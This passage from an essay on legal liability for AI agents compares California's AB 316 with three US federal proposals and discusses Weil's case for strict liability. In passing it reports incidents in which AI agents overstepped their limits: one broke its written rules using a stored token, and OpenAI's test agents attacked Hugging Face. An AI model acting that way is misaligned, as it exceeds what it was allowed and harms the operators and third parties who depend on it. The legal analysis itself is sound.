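Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejects the idea that an agent acts independently. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" at a Reuters event on 25 September. Ferguson argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, records later showed that it had been following instructions.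 He wants to use the FTC's existing powers and suggested they could cover AI developers that fail to disclose data breaches.

On this view, whoever directed the agent is responsible, and that will not always be its developer. In 2024, Ferguson dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate customer reviews. He argued that a provider whose product could be used to deceive people is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that its customers will break the law.

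Ferguson is right that software gets its access from people, but his account of instructions does not fit every incident. The PocketOS agent broke its written rules, and nobody told OpenAI's test agents to attack Hugging Face. In such cases, assigning responsibility requires asking who gave the agent its access and who failed to contain it, and these may be different companies.

### Three proposals in Congress

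The table compares California's law with three federal proposals.

| Law or proposal | Who is liable | Standard | Harms | Division of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Anyone already liable under state law who developed, modified or used the AI | Unchanged, without the autonomy defence | Those that state law already covers | State rules |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in stated cases | Negligence for design and warnings; strict liability for dangerous defects and broken warranties | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional | Unclear if both are at fault |
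| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Knowledge for operators; lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | Hacking | No rule reported |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Liable even with reasonable care | Harm that agents cause to third parties | No rule reported |

The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. A claimant challenging a system's design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, but not if the design was manifestly unreasonable.

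A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system, or intentionally misused it and so caused the harm. It could also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, even if the deployer did nothing wrong. If the developer is in court and able to pay, and the deployer neither modified nor misused the system, the court must dismiss the deployer from the case on request.

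These categories don't cover careless deployers. PocketOS, for example, stored a powerful token where its agent could find it, which was neither a deliberate modification nor intentional misuse. State negligence law might still apply, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

The bill's rule for shared fault is confusing because it combines two conflicting rules. When a developer and a deployer both contribute to a harm, each is "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The injured pedestrian could claim $300,000 from the developer under joint and several liability, but only $75,000 if each party pays just for its own portion. The bill also has no rule for dividing a loss between two developers, such as a model company and an integrator.

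The bill would bar developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. Anysphere's cap of six months' fees or $100 would be hard to defend under that rule. Another provision would apply the law to harm that occurred before Congress passed it, which could compensate earlier victims without changing how careful people had been at the time. The National Law Review notes that this provision raises concerns about fairness and due process.

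Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after a series of break-ins by AI agents. The bill would amend the hacking law and add civil and criminal liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

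Hawley had earlier said the plan would cover reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. "Should have known" is a lower standard than recklessness, closer to ordinary negligence, and is unusual for a crime that could send executives to prison. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both operator and developer. Because it was running a hacking test, it knew what its models might be able to do, and a court would focus on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

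**The CLAIM Act.** Democratic representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft would therefore close the gap in the price-comparison example if the developer can pay.

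None of the three is close to becoming law. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page lists no action on that bill since its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. News reports differ on whether Hawley and Murphy have formally introduced theirs. Roll Call and LaCasse described it as planned, while Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) called it introduced. Trahan's is a discussion draft, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

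### Objections from industry and its supporters

AI developers argue that state product liability laws do not apply to their models, according to the Future of Life Institute, which wants those laws to apply. Supporters of the industry also worry about competition with China. At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed that the United States must not fall behind. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the wider economy.

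A liability law need not favour Chinese companies in the American market. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name a US resident to receive lawsuits on their behalf, and would ban the products of those that did not. But it would impose no costs on models that Chinese companies build and use at home, so it does not address the concerns of senators who worry mainly about military or scientific competition.

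Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas has different objections. He argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers, and that it is too early to rely on tort law while standards for AI are still forming. Weil (2025) disagrees in *The Case for AI Liability*. A single federal rule would reduce the patchwork, though the AI LEAD Act would do so only partly because it lets states keep stronger protections. Frazier's point about standards is more serious under negligence, where a court must decide what a reasonable developer would have done, than under strict liability, where the court can avoid that question.

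### Weil's argument for strict liability

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for legal changes that would hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. He set out the reasoning in a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. A negligence claim usually requires identifying a precaution the developer should have taken. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful system reliably safe, a developer can take every known precaution, release a dangerous system and still owe no damages. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, likewise questions whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

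Strict liability would give the developer a reason to look for precautions that a court could not have identified, and to delay a release if it found none. It would also protect people who never agreed to the risk and had no chance to bargain over it.

For the largest harms, Weil thinks even strict liability is too weak, because a company cannot pay more than it has. In a hypothetical example, a developer worth $10 billion releases a system with a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million. It has no financial reason to spend $2 million on a safeguard that would remove the whole risk.

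Weil proposes awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, even if nobody behaved maliciously or recklessly. If such an accident has a one in ten chance of happening, adding $1 billion to the damages for it would raise the developer's expected payment by $100 million. But a court would have to estimate how likely a small accident was to become a disaster, and there may be no good data for that. He also proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that more money is available for damages and insurers have a reason to check for risks.

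The strongest reply is that a distant developer may control less than the deployer does. Brinsa explains that a deployer typically decides which systems an agent can reach, what credentials it has and how much money it can move. Anthropic trained the model in the PocketOS case but could not have known that a token was stored in an unrelated file. If the developer always pays, deployers have less reason to limit an agent's access, as with the fully reimbursed shop.

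Brinsa argues that "developer" is also too vague a label, because a model company, an integrator and a large customer may all do development work. And a company that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it after release or inspect how people use it.

Weil's rule can withstand part of this objection. A developer could be strictly liable to injured outsiders and still recover money from a careless deployer. It could also charge more to customers who give agents wide permissions, or refuse to serve them. A company that publishes a downloadable model chooses to give up these options. The reply is most convincing for everyday failures that depend on permissions. It is weak when applied to OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI set the permissions itself.

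The Future of Life Institute has tried to avoid the problem with a model strict liability bill that covers only catastrophic harm and only the few companies that train or control the most capable models. The bill exempts deployers, start-ups and ordinary software developers. Like AB 316, it rules out the defence that a model acted on its own.

### Who would own the duplicate check

Each proposal gives a different answer in the refund case, partly because each assumes a different moral rule.

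| Law or proposal | Owner of the duplicate check | Closest moral rule |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Nobody in particular | Causal contribution |
| AI LEAD Act | The integrator | Capacity |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Nobody, because paying twice is not hacking | Causal contribution, limited to parties at fault |
| CLAIM Act draft | The model company or the integrator, if the victim is a third party | Benefit and dependence |

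AB 316 would stop the integrator from arguing in its defense that the agent chose to retry on its own. The integrator could still blame the payment service for paying twice or the shop for not requiring approval. Like Kiener's account of answerability, AB 316 does not determine who should act.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the integrator would be a developer, and giving each refund a fixed reference number is the kind of reasonable alternative design the bill describes. The model company would also be a developer, but a claimant would find it harder to show that different training would have prevented the repeated refunds. The shop would not be liable because it used the agent as intended. The rationale is that whoever controls the design can best prevent the harm, so the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill presents liability as an incentive to design systems safely.

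However, the shop might not be able to sue under this law. The bill covers financial injury and refers to harm to businesses, but it lists only attorneys general and individuals as able to sue. A shopkeeper trading in her own name could probably sue, while an incorporated shop might have to persuade an attorney general to act. A successful claimant could obtain an injunction as well as damages, so a court could order the integrator to add the check. That order would directly assign the future task, which the Miami judgment against Tesla did not do.

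Hawley and Murphy's bill would not apply, because the shop had authorised its agent to issue refunds. The bill assigns responsibility by causal contribution but also requires fault, so each party answers only for its own carelessness or worse. Requiring fault makes sense for crimes, but it leaves out most accidents.

Trahan's draft would probably not help the shop either, since the shop is the agent's user and not a third party. If the agent had instead charged the shop's customers twice, they would be third parties, and the developer would have to compensate them however careful it had been. If "developer" meant the integrator, the integrator would have a strong reason to build the check. If it meant the model company, that company could not build the check itself, but it could require the integrator by contract to use fixed reference numbers when using its model for payments.

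The draft fits the dependence rule because customers have no control over the agent, and it fits the benefit rule because the developer earns money from the agent. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) defends strict liability on the benefit ground, as a way to move risk from society to companies seeking vast revenues.

None of the proposals clearly covers the payment service, which could protect every shop by refusing repeated refunds. The AI LEAD Act comes closest, because its definition of an AI system includes software that uses any computational method to facilitate actions. Read literally, this definition might include an ordinary payment program. A court might hesitate to read it so broadly, since almost all business software would then count as AI.
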